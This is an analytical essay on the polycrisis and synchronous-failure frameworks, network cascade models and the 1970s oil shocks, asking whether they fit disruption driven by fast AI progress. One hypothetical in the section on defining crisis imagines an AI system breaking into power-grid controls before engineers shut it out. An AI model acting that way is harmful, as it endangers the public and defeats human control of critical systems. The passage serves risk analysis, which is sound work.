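# Polycrisis and synchronous failure: do these frameworks fit disruption driven by AI?

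## Where the idea of a polycrisis came from

A polycrisis is a set of crises in different systems, such as finance, energy, food and health, that worsen one another, so that together they do different and usually greater harm than they would separately. The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon and his colleagues developed the related idea of synchronous failure, in which stresses build up in several systems, the systems fail close together in time, and the failures spread between them. Politicians and journalists now use "polycrisis" freely, mostly about the years since 2008, while "synchronous failure" is still used mainly in academic writing.

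The ideas of polycrisis and synchronous failure both grew out of worry about ecology, energy and finance. Fast progress in artificial intelligence may also disrupt several systems at once, but it is not obvious that these ideas apply to it, partly because people have used the word "polycrisis" to mean different things over the past thirty years.

### Morin and Kern

The French sociologist Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern introduced *polycrise* in *Terre-Patrie* (1993), as a subheading in a chapter on the planet's "agony". The contents page of the Portuguese edition, *Terra-Pátria* (Morin and Kern, 1993), lists nine problems before that subheading. Morin and Kern think anyone can see the first four: disorder in the world economy, disorder in population growth, the ecological crisis and the crisis of development. The other five are less visible and include a general crisis of the future,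 a malaise within civilisation itself and the blind, uncontrolled growth of science and technology.

Morin and Kern discuss nine problems, but they give first place to the problems' "complex intersolidarity", meaning the way each depends on the rest. In the 1999 English edition, which Patel (2026) quotes in *Polycrisis*, they write that there is "no single vital problem, but many vital problems". If they are right, a government that picks out the worst problem and treats it alone has misread its situation, however well it chooses.

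Patel, in *Where the danger lies*, describes the mechanism they had in mind as circular loops in which each disaster makes the others worse, on timescales that do not line up. Morin gave a worked example much later. Climate change drives people from their homes, wrote Morin (2025), in *The Polycrisis Demands a Renewed Humanism*; forced migration feeds xenophobia and nationalism; nationalism weakens cooperation between countries; and weaker cooperation speeds up ecological collapse, which closes the loop. (The same article dates the word to 1999, the year of the translation, so even its inventor is not a safe guide to its history.)

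The historian Gary Gerstle interprets the word "polycrisis" as a reaction to the uncertainty that followed the fall of the Soviet Union. Patel disagrees because Morin had been thinking about crisis since the student protests of 1968 and the environmental movement that soon followed. Patel's account fits the dates better, since *From Crisology to Polycrisis* (Mesnil-Duprat, 2026) traces the groundwork for the idea to a 1976 essay in which Morin went back to the Greek *krisis* and proposed a general theory of crises.

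That genealogy, a preprint, also suggests why English readers took so long to notice. The 1999 translation turned the noun *polycrise* into an adjective, "polycrisical", which was unlikely to catch on. In a review of 257 academic texts from 1993 to 2024, Mesnil-Duprat found that all of the specialised literature cited Morin up to 2006, but only 6% did in 2022–2024. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because figures on agreement with a second coder were not yet available, but coding differences are unlikely to explain such a steep fall. Most people who write about the polycrisis today seem to have got the word from someone other than Morin.

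### From Brussels to Davos

In sustainability research, the South African scholar Mark Swilling used "polycrisis" from 2013 to describe interactions between crises in the global political economy that multiply their overall impact. This is a narrower claim than that of Morin and Kern, who had seen the entanglement of crises itself as the chief problem of the age.

The other was European politics. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, told a congress of French mayors in May 2016 that Europe was in a state of polycrisis, with terrorism as one of several simultaneous crises. A month later, two days before the British referendum on leaving the European Union, Juncker (2016) used the word again in *Speech by President Jean-Claude Juncker at the Annual General Meeting*, delivered to Greek business leaders. He named security threats, the refugee crisis and the referendum,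 and said that they had "not only arrived at the same time. They also feed each other".

Those two sentences distinguish crises that coincide from crises that interact about as clearly as anyone has. But Juncker did not say how the crises fed each other, and the effect he described was a sense of doubt in people's minds, which is very different from ecological collapse. Scholars of the European Union later used his sense of the term to divide history into periods. Nicoli and Zeitlin, whom Bieler (2026) cites, count a first European polycrisis of sovereign debt and migration (2009–2016) and a second of Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine (from 2020).

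The economic historian Adam Tooze did most to make the word common. He used it in 2021 when writing about the pandemic, and on 20 October 2022 Mackenzie and Sahay (2022) credited him with popularising it over the previous year in *An Introduction*, the first issue of the newsletter *The Polycrisis*. His best-known statement of the idea, *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* (Tooze, 2022), appeared in the *Financial Times* eight days later. He wrote that a problem becomes a crisis when it "challenges our ability to cope and thus threatens ...". In a polycrisis, different kinds of shocks interact so that together they are more overwhelming than the sum of the parts.

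Tooze measured a crisis against the capacity to cope, whereas Swilling had looked at its impact. Under Tooze's wording, an event that leaves a government helpless could count as a crisis before it has hurt many people.

The World Economic Forum said the word "polycrisis" was "in the air" at its annual meeting in Davos in January 2023. The Forum's *What is the Polycrisis?* explains it as crises in economics, politics, geopolitics and the environment that feed into each other. The term immediately drew objections, along with a rapid increase in new writing. Mesnil-Duprat counts fewer than 100 mentions a year in Google Scholar before 2020 and more than 7,600 in 2025. By then, there was also confusion about who had coined the term. Tooze had named Juncker and Morin as its sources in his 2022 essay, but three years later, in *Chartbook 407*, he described it as a phrase he had "coined".

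Tooze had also begun to doubt the idea. Patel reports that in September 2025 he asked why markets were so calm if everything was in crisis, and observed that many of the current disruptions were deliberate. Unlike a pandemic, flattening a city or subverting a central bank is somebody's decision, and Tooze thought "crisis" a poor name for an act of aggression. The Cascade Institute's definition, below, covers harm according to its scale and speed, whether or not anyone intended it. That suits AI reasonably well, since some of the harms people fear from it would be deliberate and others would be accidents.

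### Synchronous failure

Homer-Dixon approached the subject through timing, asking why separate breakdowns might all come in the same few years, whereas Morin and Kern had asked how the problems of the age were connected. In *The Upside of Down* (2006), he argued that population, energy, environmental, climate and economic pressures were all rising together, and that a society able to handle any one of them might still break down if several became critical at once. He added that the growing speed and connectedness of human activity, and the growing power of small groups to destroy, worsen the effects of any such pressure.

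Homer-Dixon and ten co-authors, several of them ecologists, turned this into a formal account in 2015. *Synchronous Failure* argues that recent global crises share an emerging causal pattern that future crises may increasingly follow. Homer-Dixon says the paper describes the pattern's "deep causes, intermediate processes, and ultimate outcomes". The ecologists' involvement matters because their field already had models of how a lake or forest can absorb pressure for years and then change state abruptly.

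The two lines of work came together at the Cascade Institute, the research centre in British Columbia that Homer-Dixon founded. In 2022 he and Scott Janzwood published a discussion paper there, *What Is a Global Polycrisis?*, which traced the word through European studies and sustainability research to Morin and Kern, according to Aeon's *The case for polycrisis as a keyword of our interconnected times*. The institute's researchers kept Morin's term but gave it a causal theory drawn from ecology and the work on synchronous failure. Mesnil-Duprat thinks this replaced Morin's philosophy of the whole with resilience science, which is probably right. The change also made the idea testable, because the theory names parts that may not match a given case.

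### The Cascade Institute's definitions

The institute defines a system as a set of causally connected parts that holds together as a whole, such as finance, energy, food or health. The researchers divide the world into eight such systems but admit that the boundaries are hard to draw, because systems constantly exchange energy, matter, information and living things.

A crisis is a sudden event, or linked series of events, that seriously harms many people in a short time. The word "sudden" excludes vast but stable harms. The researchers give slavery and imperialism as examples, since both caused immense suffering over centuries precisely because they did not break down. By the same reasoning, if AI left large numbers of people permanently poorer or less free and the arrangement then held steady, the result might be dreadful without being a crisis.

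A polycrisis is a causal entanglement of crises in several systems. The institute reserves "global polycrisis" for entanglements across global systems that significantly worsen humanity's prospects, but allows that the same thing can happen within a region or a single country. It deliberately leaves the threshold of harm vague so that later work can settle it.

Tooze, in *Chartbook 165*, quotes the first version of the definition, which described a polycrisis as at least three systemic risks that act on one another and could together set off a "cascading, runaway failure" in nature and society, irreversibly and catastrophically degrading humanity's prospects. A systemic risk is the chance that a disruption in one part of a system will spread through the whole of it and perhaps beyond, as a bank failure can spread to other banks and then to employers. In 2022 the institute stopped requiring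 the harm to be irreversible or catastrophic, but began requiring that it actually happen. Systemic risks can exist for decades without hurting anyone, so they no longer count as a polycrisis on their own.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, which a single event, such as a large asteroid impact, could cause. A polycrisis involves at least two crises and can be far less severe than extinction, although the definition doesn't exclude extinction. People who worry about AI often have extinction in mind. If a single AI system killed everyone by one route, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a polycrisis.

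The institute's definition of crisis requires actual harm to many people, so a near miss does not count. Even the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 does not qualify, because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war but did not fight one. The institute's researchers accept this because governments often declare a crisis to justify emergency measures, and a test based on harm already done is harder to manipulate than one based on predicted harm.

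Other scholars in the field define a crisis as a period of high and generally rising risk that calls for urgent decisions. By this definition 1962 counts, and the term covers the weeks in which a decision can still prevent the damage. The choice of definition matters for AI. Suppose an AI system broke into the controls of a power grid and engineers shut it out with an hour to spare. This would not count as a crisis under the institute's harm-based definition, though most people would want a theory of AI-driven crisis to cover it. The harm-based definition is still better for comparing past cases, because historians can check deaths and lost incomes more easily than they can reconstruct how likely a disaster was.

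### One driver instead of many

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI doing the work of improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the possibility in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could design one better than itself. Today, this would mean AI systems taking over more and more of the research that produces their successors. Each generation would speed up work on the next, and progress that might have taken decades would take a few years or less. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen and how fast it could go, since experiments, chips and electricity could all hold it back. If it did happen, societies would face many problems in a short period, in security, employment, politics and other fields, all from the same source.

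Most earlier users of the word, by contrast, described several causes that had become entangled. Morin and Kern denied that any one problem was the vital one, the troubles Juncker described had separate origins, and Tooze thought it was no longer plausible to point to a single cause. Patel is one exception. He sees today's crises as expressions of a single larger one, the exhaustion of a long phase of capitalism.

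In the institute's sense, crises form a polycrisis only when they interact, so a shared cause is not enough. Suppose a drought ruins a harvest and also empties the reservoir behind a hydroelectric dam. The drought has caused both a food crisis and an energy crisis, but so far the two harms simply add up. If the power cuts then stop the irrigation pumps and ruin the next harvest too, the energy crisis has made the food crisis worse, and the two have become a polycrisis.

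Crises that are all driven by accelerating AI capability might worsen one another or only arrive together, and the right response depends on which. If they only arrive together, slowing AI eases all of them, and each remaining problem can go to the people who know it best. If they worsen one another, slowing AI beforehand may still help, but feedback loops between the crises could continue even after AI capability stops accelerating.

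## How the models say crises begin, spread and coincide

Two models supply most of the vocabulary for how crises start and spread. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) sets out the first, and *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) describes the second, which the Cascade Institute now uses. Both models consist of diagrams and definitions and do not produce forecasts. They borrow from ecology and network science, which have equations, but some of those equations support the models less than one might expect.

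### Three trends and three processes

Homer-Dixon and colleagues start from three long-term trends. The first is the growing scale of economic activity compared with the natural world that supplies it. They estimate that since the 1950s the world economy has grown nearly twentyfold, while the resources taken from nature and the waste returned to it have grown about sevenfold. The second trend is connectivity, meaning the density, capacity and speed of the links that carry goods, energy and information. The third is homogeneity. Institutions, farming methods and technologies are growing more alike around the world, partly because firms seeking economies of scale remove variety and spare capacity. Connectivity and homogeneity reinforce each other, since things that already work the same way are easier to connect.

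The trends create slow stresses, such as a warming climate, in many systems at once, and they let a local failure spread farther and faster. They also reduce coping capacity, a society's or institution's ability to absorb stress without breaking down, because the people who run a tightly connected system find it harder to see what is happening inside it. The trends can also conflict. A highly connected society needs a lot of cheap energy, but in 2015 the authors thought energy was becoming steadily more costly to extract.

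The first of the three crisis processes in the synchronous failure framework is the "long fuse big bang", in which stress builds slowly in a system until the system's behaviour changes abruptly. Samuel Huntington made an early version of this argument in political science in 1968, when he wrote that countries become unstable if political participation outgrows the institutions that have to handle it. Complexity science describes the abrupt change in two ways. A system may flip into another state, as when a clear lake turns murky, or it may release stored energy, as a snow slope does in an avalanche. Avalanches come in all sizes, and very large ones are rare but possible, so a long run of small ones is little evidence that a large one won't happen.

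In the process called "simultaneous stresses", two or more stresses combine within one system. The stresses may or may not cause each other, and their effects may add or multiply. An outbreak of malaria, for example, needs both a parasite and a mosquito, so removing either prevents it. One stress can also hide another. Sulphate pollution cools the region beneath it and so masks some of the warming from greenhouse gases.

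In the remaining process, the "ramifying cascade", a sudden shock to one part of a tightly connected network spreads along the links and does damage far away.

The model divides these processes into two stages. In the slow first stage, stresses combine inside systems that are still largely separate, until each system is close to failing. Triggers then start a crisis in each. In the fast second stage, the crises combine into one larger crisis and cascade outward. Stresses therefore coincide twice in the model, as slow pressures before the triggers and as fast crises after them. The authors illustrate the model with the financial, energy and food crises of 2008.

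Homer-Dixon and colleagues think that systems reach a critical point together because they have been influencing each other for years. If that is right, simultaneous crises need a causal explanation and should become more common as the links between systems multiply. The common term "perfect storm" suggests instead that crises coincide through bad luck.

They expect the resulting crises to be more global, faster, more likely to involve several systems, and more "biophysical in origin" than past ones. A crisis that began with AI software could easily have the first three properties, but it would have the fourth only to the extent that AI's use of electricity, water and minerals contributed to it.

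People under pressure invent things, and some societies have come out of a crisis better organised than they went in, so the model can seem too gloomy. The authors reply that recovery used to rely on outside help. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the disaster was limited and much of the world could help. In a tightly coupled world, there may be few unaffected places left to send money, goods and knowledge. The authors describe this century as a race between worsening problems and a growing but uncertain ability to solve them. They admit that they do not know how it will end, so neither a good outcome nor a bad one would count strongly against the model.

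### Overload

Homer-Dixon and colleagues define the point of failure as a ratio. When stress divided by coping capacity exceeds one, the system is in overload.

Suppose a country's health service faces two stresses, an ageing population (worth 4 units) and a shortage of nurses (worth 5), and has a coping capacity of 10. If the stresses simply add, the ratio of stress to capacity is 9/10, or 0.9, and the service copes. Then a banking crisis forces the government to spend its emergency reserves, which reduces the health service's capacity to 8. The ratio rises to 9/8, or 1.125, and the service fails. An official who tracked only the stresses would have had no warning, because neither stress had grown.

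Overload can also happen when stresses make each other worse. If the shortage of nurses leaves old people sicker, and their extra needs drive more nurses to quit, the two stresses may total 11 instead of 9. The ratio of stress to capacity is then 11/10, or 1.1, even though capacity is still 10.

Even when stresses simply add, each can be necessary for overload. Stresses of 4 and 7, for example, exceed a capacity of 10 only together. The 2015 paper overlooks this when it says that each stress is necessary if stresses multiply, but that any one could be enough by itself if they add. A government needs to know whether removing one stress would prevent overload, and that depends on the sizes of the stresses as well as on how they combine. Lawrence and colleagues handle this better. They call an outcome "over-determined" when several causes are each sufficient, so that removing one achieves nothing,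 and speak of "interactive causation" when every cause is necessary, so that removing any one prevents the outcome. They add that it may take further research to tell which applies.

Measuring stress and coping capacity is a harder problem. The 2015 definition assumes that valid, reliable and independent instruments exist for both, and independence is the hardest requirement to meet. If the only evidence of low capacity is that the system failed, then saying that it failed from overload explains nothing. Some systems do have independent measures. Engineers know the reserve margin of a power grid, and regulators know roughly how much capital a bank has. Nobody has a similar measure of a whole society's ability to cope, partly because that ability depends so much on what people choose to do. The 2015 definition uses "coping capacity" instead of the ecologists' "resilience" for that reason.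 Unlike a lake responding to fertiliser, a finance ministry chooses how to respond to a bank run, and it may choose badly.

For these reasons, it is probably best to use overload to organise questions about a case. An analyst would then look at reserves as well as pressures, and consider whether two crises in unrelated fields are drawing on the same reserves, such as ministers' time, the emergency budget and public patience.

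### Stress, trigger and crisis

The 2024 model by Lawrence and colleagues starts with a single system, where a crisis occurs when a slow stress meets a fast trigger. Stresses act over years or decades and are somewhat predictable, whereas triggers act within seconds to weeks and are mostly unpredictable. For instance, drought dries out a forest, and lightning sets it alight.

The paper describes several kinds of stress. Pressures build up like strain along a geological fault, while depletion is the gradual loss of something useful, such as fertile soil. A contradiction is a process that undermines itself, as when unregulated markets damage the environment and social stability they depend on. A vulnerability is a new way a system could fail as it grows more complex. Triggers may come from another system, like an oil price spike that hits farming, or they may be close to random. The paper gives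 the example of the fruit vendor in Sidi Bouzid, Tunisia, whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring.

They use a picture from ecology, called a stability landscape, to explain why the same trigger can be harmless one year and disastrous the next. In this picture, a ball rolls about in a valley. The ball's position represents the current state of the system, and the valley represents the system's normal range of behaviour. Small shocks move the ball, but the slopes return it towards the bottom. The slopes represent balancing feedbacks, which are processes that counteract a change, such as high prices that lead people to buy less oil. As stress accumulates, the valley gets shallower, until a push that would once have made no difference sends the ball over the edge.

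Once out of the valley, the ball may roll back in, settle in another valley, or keep rolling without settling anywhere. Ecologists call the second outcome a regime shift or critical transition. It can be very hard to undo because of hysteresis, which means that conditions have to improve well beyond the point at which the system flipped before it will flip back. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) gives hysteresis as the reason some of these shifts are impossible to reverse. Lawrence and colleagues call the third outcome a systemic crisis, which adds instability to the earlier test of sudden, serious harm.

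The landscape is easy to understand, but it reduces a system to one dimension, and nobody has measured the valley in which the world economy or the international order sits. An analyst who says that the valley has become shallower is usually making a judgement from general knowledge, which may be sound, but the picture adds no evidence for it.

Lawrence and colleagues advise governments to concentrate on stresses rather than triggers. In 2023, during Canada's worst wildfire season on record, some politicians blamed lightning and careless campers, both of which Canada has always had. As long as the forests stay dry and badly managed, something will set them alight. This advice seems right when triggers are plentiful, as they are for wildfires, but less convincing when triggers are few and somebody controls them. If one company were about to release a dangerous AI model, stopping the release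 might be much easier than strengthening every system the model could damage.

AI also fits awkwardly into the model's timescales. Triggers take weeks at most and stresses take years, so a leap in AI capability over six months would be neither. The model's wildfire example is looser, since its drought lasts only months. The distinction between triggers and stresses matters because the model assumes that people can see stresses coming. If a stress built up in months, institutions would have much less warning, and some would still be collecting data on it when the trigger came.

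### Common stresses, domino effects and feedbacks

Trouble can pass between systems at any of these points, and three patterns cover most of the possibilities.

A common stress is a pressure that weakens several systems at once. An ageing population raises the demand for health care and leaves fewer workers to pay for it, which strains public finances. Stresses in different systems may also affect each other. Lawrence and colleagues describe how people who spend most of their income on food cannot invest in schooling or a business, so insecurity in the food system deepens poverty in the economy, which in turn makes food less secure.

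In a domino effect, a crisis in one system starts or worsens a crisis in another. If the price of oil jumps, some farmers can't afford to plant or harvest, and a food shortage follows. The first crisis may only add to a slow stress in the other system, without triggering the second crisis itself. The second crisis could then come years later, and few people would connect them.

Ecologists' work suggests that this domino pattern requires rather special conditions. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a change will spread down a whole chain of systems if each is already near its threshold. A cascade can also skip more resilient systems in the chain. The review cites street protests that began in one place and spread across a large region without reaching several countries in it. A domino theory of crisis therefore needs to account for how close each system was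 to failure beforehand, which again raises the problem of measuring stress and capacity.

An inter-systemic feedback is a loop in which crises in two or more systems keep acting on each other. For example, a pandemic can fill hospitals and exhaust their staff. The hospitals then treat and isolate fewer patients, so the disease spreads further and more people need care. Lawrence and colleagues consider these loops the main danger in a polycrisis and the reason crises synchronise. A loop can leave a government unable to end either crisis without first ending the other. It can also outlast its original cause, whereas a one-way chain of effects stops after reaching the last system.

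The institute's researchers map these connections with arrows from cause to effect. In a domino diagram, time runs from left to right, so no arrow may point backwards. Feedback diagrams omit the timeline to show loops. The researchers warn that more than about twelve items on a map will overwhelm the reader. They suggest looking first for the items with the most incoming arrows, which are the most vulnerable, and those with the most outgoing arrows, which may be the best places to intervene.

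One weakness of these maps is that all the arrows look alike, whether they rest on a dataset, a careful study, a survey, discussions with interested parties or intuition. A more serious weakness is that the feedback diagrams in the 2024 guide show only reinforcing loops, in which a problem makes itself worse. They leave out balancing loops, which counteract a change, as when food prices rise and farmers plant more. The guide acknowledges balancing loops and says that more advanced diagrams include them, but omitting them makes any set of systems look as if it were about to get out of control.

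The Cascade Institute has since moved to a more systematic method called cross-impact balance analysis, in which analysts score how far each possible state of one system favours or hinders the possible states of the others. Its *Polycrisis Core Model* uses this method to look for combinations of conditions in 2040 that would sustain one another. The institute calls these combinations "consistent scenarios", and some would be good and others catastrophic. Unlike the feedback diagrams, this method can include influences that oppose each other.

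### Why connected systems can fail suddenly

Both models rest on the idea that highly connected and homogeneous systems are prone to sudden change. The usual explanation is that when the parts of a system differ and have few links, they fail at different times, so the whole declines gradually. When the parts are alike and closely linked, neighbours support a weakening part, and the whole looks healthy for longer. But the neighbours have the same weaknesses and are wearing out too, so when the support runs out they tend to fail together. Homer-Dixon and colleagues accept that the links that spread a failure can also bring in what is needed to repair it.

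Network theorists have made part of this argument precise. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied two networks that rely on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them and run on their electricity. (The preprint led to a widely cited 2010 article in *Nature*.) In the model, each node in either network depends on one node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

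When some nodes in A are destroyed at random, their partners in B fail immediately. The losses break both networks into fragments, but in different places because the networks are wired differently. Nodes cut off from the rest of A take down their partners in B. This cuts off more nodes in B, which take down their partners in A. The failures continue back and forth until they stop spreading or both networks have failed completely.

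In a single network with random links, the share of nodes still working at the end, P, satisfies P = p(1 − e^(−kP)), where p is the share that survive the initial damage and k is the average number of links per node. The term e^(−kP) is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the surviving main body, so a working node must have escaped the initial damage and have at least one link to that body. With two interdependent networks, the node's partner must also have a link to the main body of its own network, which squares the bracket, giving P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

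Squaring the bracket makes the collapse abrupt. In a single network, P falls smoothly to zero as the initial damage increases, but in the interdependent pair it falls for a while and then drops to zero from well above it. With k = 4, about 37% of the interdependent system still works at the end if the initial damage destroys 38% of the nodes, but nothing works if it destroys 39%. A single network with the same number of links would still have about 54% of its nodes working after losing 39%, and would not disintegrate completely until it had lost 75%. More generally, Buldyrev and colleagues report that a single random network needs an average of more than one link per node to hold together, while an interdependent pair needs about 2.46. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of later work, draws the same contrast between gradual breakdown in isolated networks and abrupt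 collapse in interdependent ones.

In a small enough system, a tiny initial failure can cause a widespread one. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives an example in which one power station fails, which shuts down the servers that rely on it and then the stations that rely on those servers, until the blackout covers more than half of the system.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a cascade takes the most steps when the damage is only just past the critical level. For a long stretch, each step removes very few nodes, and someone inside the system could reasonably conclude that the worst was over before the collapse speeds up.

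The model only partly supports the claims about connectivity. Extra links within a network make the system tougher, because a node that loses one link has others. The abrupt collapse comes from dependence between networks, where a node has one partner and no substitute. A warning that the world is dangerously "connected" could refer to either. For example, more trading partners may protect a country from famine, while reliance on a single supplier of fertiliser exposes it.

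Buldyrev and colleagues compared networks with the same average number of links, some in which all nodes had equal numbers and others in which a few hubs had very many. In a single network, hubs protect against random damage. In interdependent networks, the more equal networks survived better, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. This seems to conflict with Homer-Dixon and colleagues' view of homogeneity, but they were concerned with uniformity in crops, software and institutions, where one flaw is present everywhere at once, rather than in the number of links. If hospitals, banks and grid operators all relied on the same AI model, a fault in it could affect them all on the same day without spreading from one to another. Buldyrev and colleagues' model leaves this out because its initial damage strikes nodes at random.

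The model also has no repairs, spare parts or engineers switching to manual control, and every node depends totally on its partner. It shows that interdependence can turn a gradual decline into a sudden collapse, but only evidence about food, finance and energy can establish whether they are interdependent enough for that to happen.

### Interaction and common cause

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a usable definition of what it means for harms to interact: the harm from several factors operating together is much greater than the sum of the harms that each would cause in isolation. If H stands for harm, and A and B are two crises, then interaction in this sense means that

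H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B).

If crisis A alone would do 10 units of harm, crisis B alone 6, and the two together 25, their interaction accounts for 9. Homer-Dixon's team sets a slightly weaker condition than Bales does, requiring only that the joint harm be "different from, and usually greater than" the sum of the separate harms.

Bales notes that one must avoid double counting. Suppose that a banking crisis causes a food crisis. If H(A) includes the hunger that followed from the banking crisis, and H(B) is the same hunger, then the right-hand side includes that hunger twice, which can hide a real interaction. The solution is to define H(A) as the harm in a world where A happens and something prevents B. This definition is clear, but applying it means estimating what would have happened in a world that nobody has observed.

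A domino effect can occur without any interaction in this sense. If A triggers B and the harms are still 10 and 6, the total is 16, so neither has made the other more harmful. The domino effect makes things worse by making B more likely.

Unlike both of these, a common cause can make crises A and B arrive together even though neither affects the other. Suppose the common cause is the pace of some technology, which is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each crisis has a probability of 0.6 if the pace is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. At either pace, A and B are independent of each other.

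Each crisis then has an overall probability of ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4. If the two were unrelated, both would happen with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but here the probability is ½ × 0.6² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.20. Although A does not cause B, its arrival is evidence that the pace is fast, so the chance of B rises from 0.4 to 0.5 once A has struck.

A domino effect with no common driver can produce the same frequencies. If A has a probability of 0.4, and B has a probability of 0.5 when A happens and 1/3 when it doesn't, then B's overall probability is again 0.4 and the probability of both is again 0.20. Even a perfect record of which crises occurred together therefore could not show which explanation was true.

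An intervention has different effects in the two stories. If a government prevents A, the chance of B falls from 0.40 to 0.33 under the domino story but stays at 0.40 under the common-cause story. Slowing the driver, however, would cut the chance of each crisis to 0.2 and the chance of both to 0.04.

A common cause does not by itself raise the average harm. If each crisis does one unit of harm and the harms add, the expected total is 0.8, the same as for two unrelated crises with the same probabilities. But a common cause raises both the chance that both crises happen (from 0.16 to 0.20) and the chance that neither does (from 0.36 to 0.40). This may leave a society with fixed reserves worse off, since it goes into overload only in years when both crises strike.

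A common cause can lead to more interaction between crises by making them more likely to coincide, even if it does not create the way they interact. Suppose that two simultaneous crises do 3 extra units of harm because they compete for the same emergency services. If the crises are unrelated, the probability that they coincide is 0.16, and the expected extra harm is 0.16 × 3 = 0.48. If they share a cause, the probability is 0.20, and the expected extra harm is 0.20 × 3 = 0.60.

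Writers on polycrisis and on ecological cascades have often failed to distinguish crises that interact from crises that merely happen at the same time. *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries* (Bertolami and Elísio, 2025) uses methods from physics to model human pressure on the planet. For two pressures h₁ and h₂, the core of its formula is h₁ + h₂ + g·h₁h₂, where g measures how strongly the pressures interact. If g is zero, they simply add. But Bertolami and Elísio then say that a polycrisis arises whenever at least two social or political troubles are getting worse at the same time, which a single common cause could produce even if the troubles didn't interact.

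The same ambiguity appears in ecology. *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (2021) reports that some researchers use "cascade" only when one system's tipping causes another's, while others use it for any sequence of abrupt changes, whether or not they are causally linked. *Network resilience* (2020) summarises a comparison of 30 kinds of regime shift and 77 drivers, which found that about half of the regime shifts may have causal links with one another, but that domino effects were not common. The review treats shared drivers as a separate form of connection. Ecosystems are very different from banks and governments, but the ecologists had better data than anyone studying global crises has, and their results do not support the assumption that crises which coincide must be causing one another.

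The 2024 model has a similar problem. Lawrence and colleagues include common stresses among the pathways that can produce a polycrisis, although a shared cause is not enough under the institute's own definition. They are more careful elsewhere, and criticise the World Economic Forum's risk maps for showing only correlations between risks that people believe to be connected.

In the 2015 model, the three trends are common causes because each puts stress on many systems, while the links between the systems are supposed to make them fail together. Homer-Dixon and colleagues also suggest, provisionally, that the global energy system causes much of the synchronisation, because nearly everything else runs on it. This could mean that an energy shock passes from one system to the next or that it hits all of them directly, and these two possibilities would call for different remedies.

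In principle, a researcher could tell the cases apart by holding the driver constant. In the common-cause example, A and B occur together in 36% of the periods when the pace is fast, which is the rate expected by chance. A higher rate would point to a direct effect or another shared driver. There are seldom enough historical periods for this comparison, so researchers have to trace which crisis came first, what passed from one system to the other, and whether the second crisis was already on its way.

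## The 1970s: oil, inflation and the question of a common cause

Lawrence and colleagues count the 1970s as an earlier polycrisis, though they acknowledge that some may doubt it was truly global. In their account, conflicts in the Middle East caused energy shortages that worsened stagflation (high inflation in a stagnant or shrinking economy). The decade is a useful test because economists have studied it closely, and some think oil was more a symptom of the decade's troubles than the cause.

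### From the dollar to the debt crisis

After the Second World War, the Bretton Woods system tied other currencies to the dollar at fixed rates, and the United States promised to exchange foreign central banks' dollars for gold. In August 1971, President Nixon ended that promise and imposed price controls. The fixed rates then broke down in stages until early 1973.

Food prices rose next, after poor harvests. In a history of oil shocks, the economist James Hamilton reports that American producer prices for foodstuffs and animal feed rose by 96% between August 1971 and August 1973, while crude oil prices rose by only 10%.

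On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Ten days later, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) raised the official price of its main grade of crude to $5.12 a barrel, from $2.90 in February. The next day, its Arab members announced an embargo on countries they saw as supporting Israel. By November, the Arab members were producing 4.4 million barrels a day less than in September, a drop equal to 7.5% of world output. The Persian Gulf producers then doubled the price on 1 January 1974.

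The second shock began with strikes in Iran in the autumn of 1978. By January 1979 Iran's output had fallen by 4.8 million barrels a day, about 7% of the world total, and other producers replaced only about a third of this. Iraq's attack on Iran in September 1980 removed another 6% for a few months. The price of oil rose from $19 a barrel in May 1979 to $39 in February 1981.

The US Federal Reserve tightened monetary policy sharply from late 1979 under its new chairman, Paul Volcker. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and much of Latin America soon had the same problem.

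In *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?*, Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian (2002) give American growth and inflation for each phase of the business cycle. They measure inflation by the rise in the GDP deflator, a price index for what a country produces.

| Period | Growth in real output (% a year) | Inflation (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970 to late 1973 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Late 1973 to early 1975 | −1.8 | 9.6 |
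| Early 1975 to early 1980 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Early to mid-1980 | −3.5 | 8.9 |
| Mid-1980 to mid-1981 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Mid-1981 to late 1982 | −1.3 | 6.1 |
| Late 1982 to mid-1990 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Inflation usually eases in a recession, but in the recessions that began in 1973 and 1980 it was higher than in the expansion before.

### Oil as the trigger

In the polycrisis account, the embargo triggered a crisis in a system already under stress. Until the late 1960s, American oilfields had spare capacity, which the United States could use to supply Europe and Japan in an emergency. By March 1971 the oilfields were producing all they could. Imports grew from 19% of American oil consumption in 1967 to 36% in 1973.

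The Suez crisis of 1956 removed 10.1% of world oil output, more than the 1973 embargo did. Europe had to ration fuel, but world production was back to normal by February 1957, partly because American exports increased. The crisis had a milder effect on the oil market than the embargo because there were reserves to draw on, as the stress-and-trigger model would predict.

The harm spread from oil to other systems. Higher oil prices raised the cost of transport, heating and fertiliser. Workers asked for higher wages to keep up with prices, which made even goods that used little oil more expensive. Poorer countries that imported oil borrowed to pay for it, often from Western banks that were looking for borrowers for the oil exporters' deposits. Many of these loans had floating interest rates, so when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, the borrowers' payments went up while the recession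 reduced demand for their exports.

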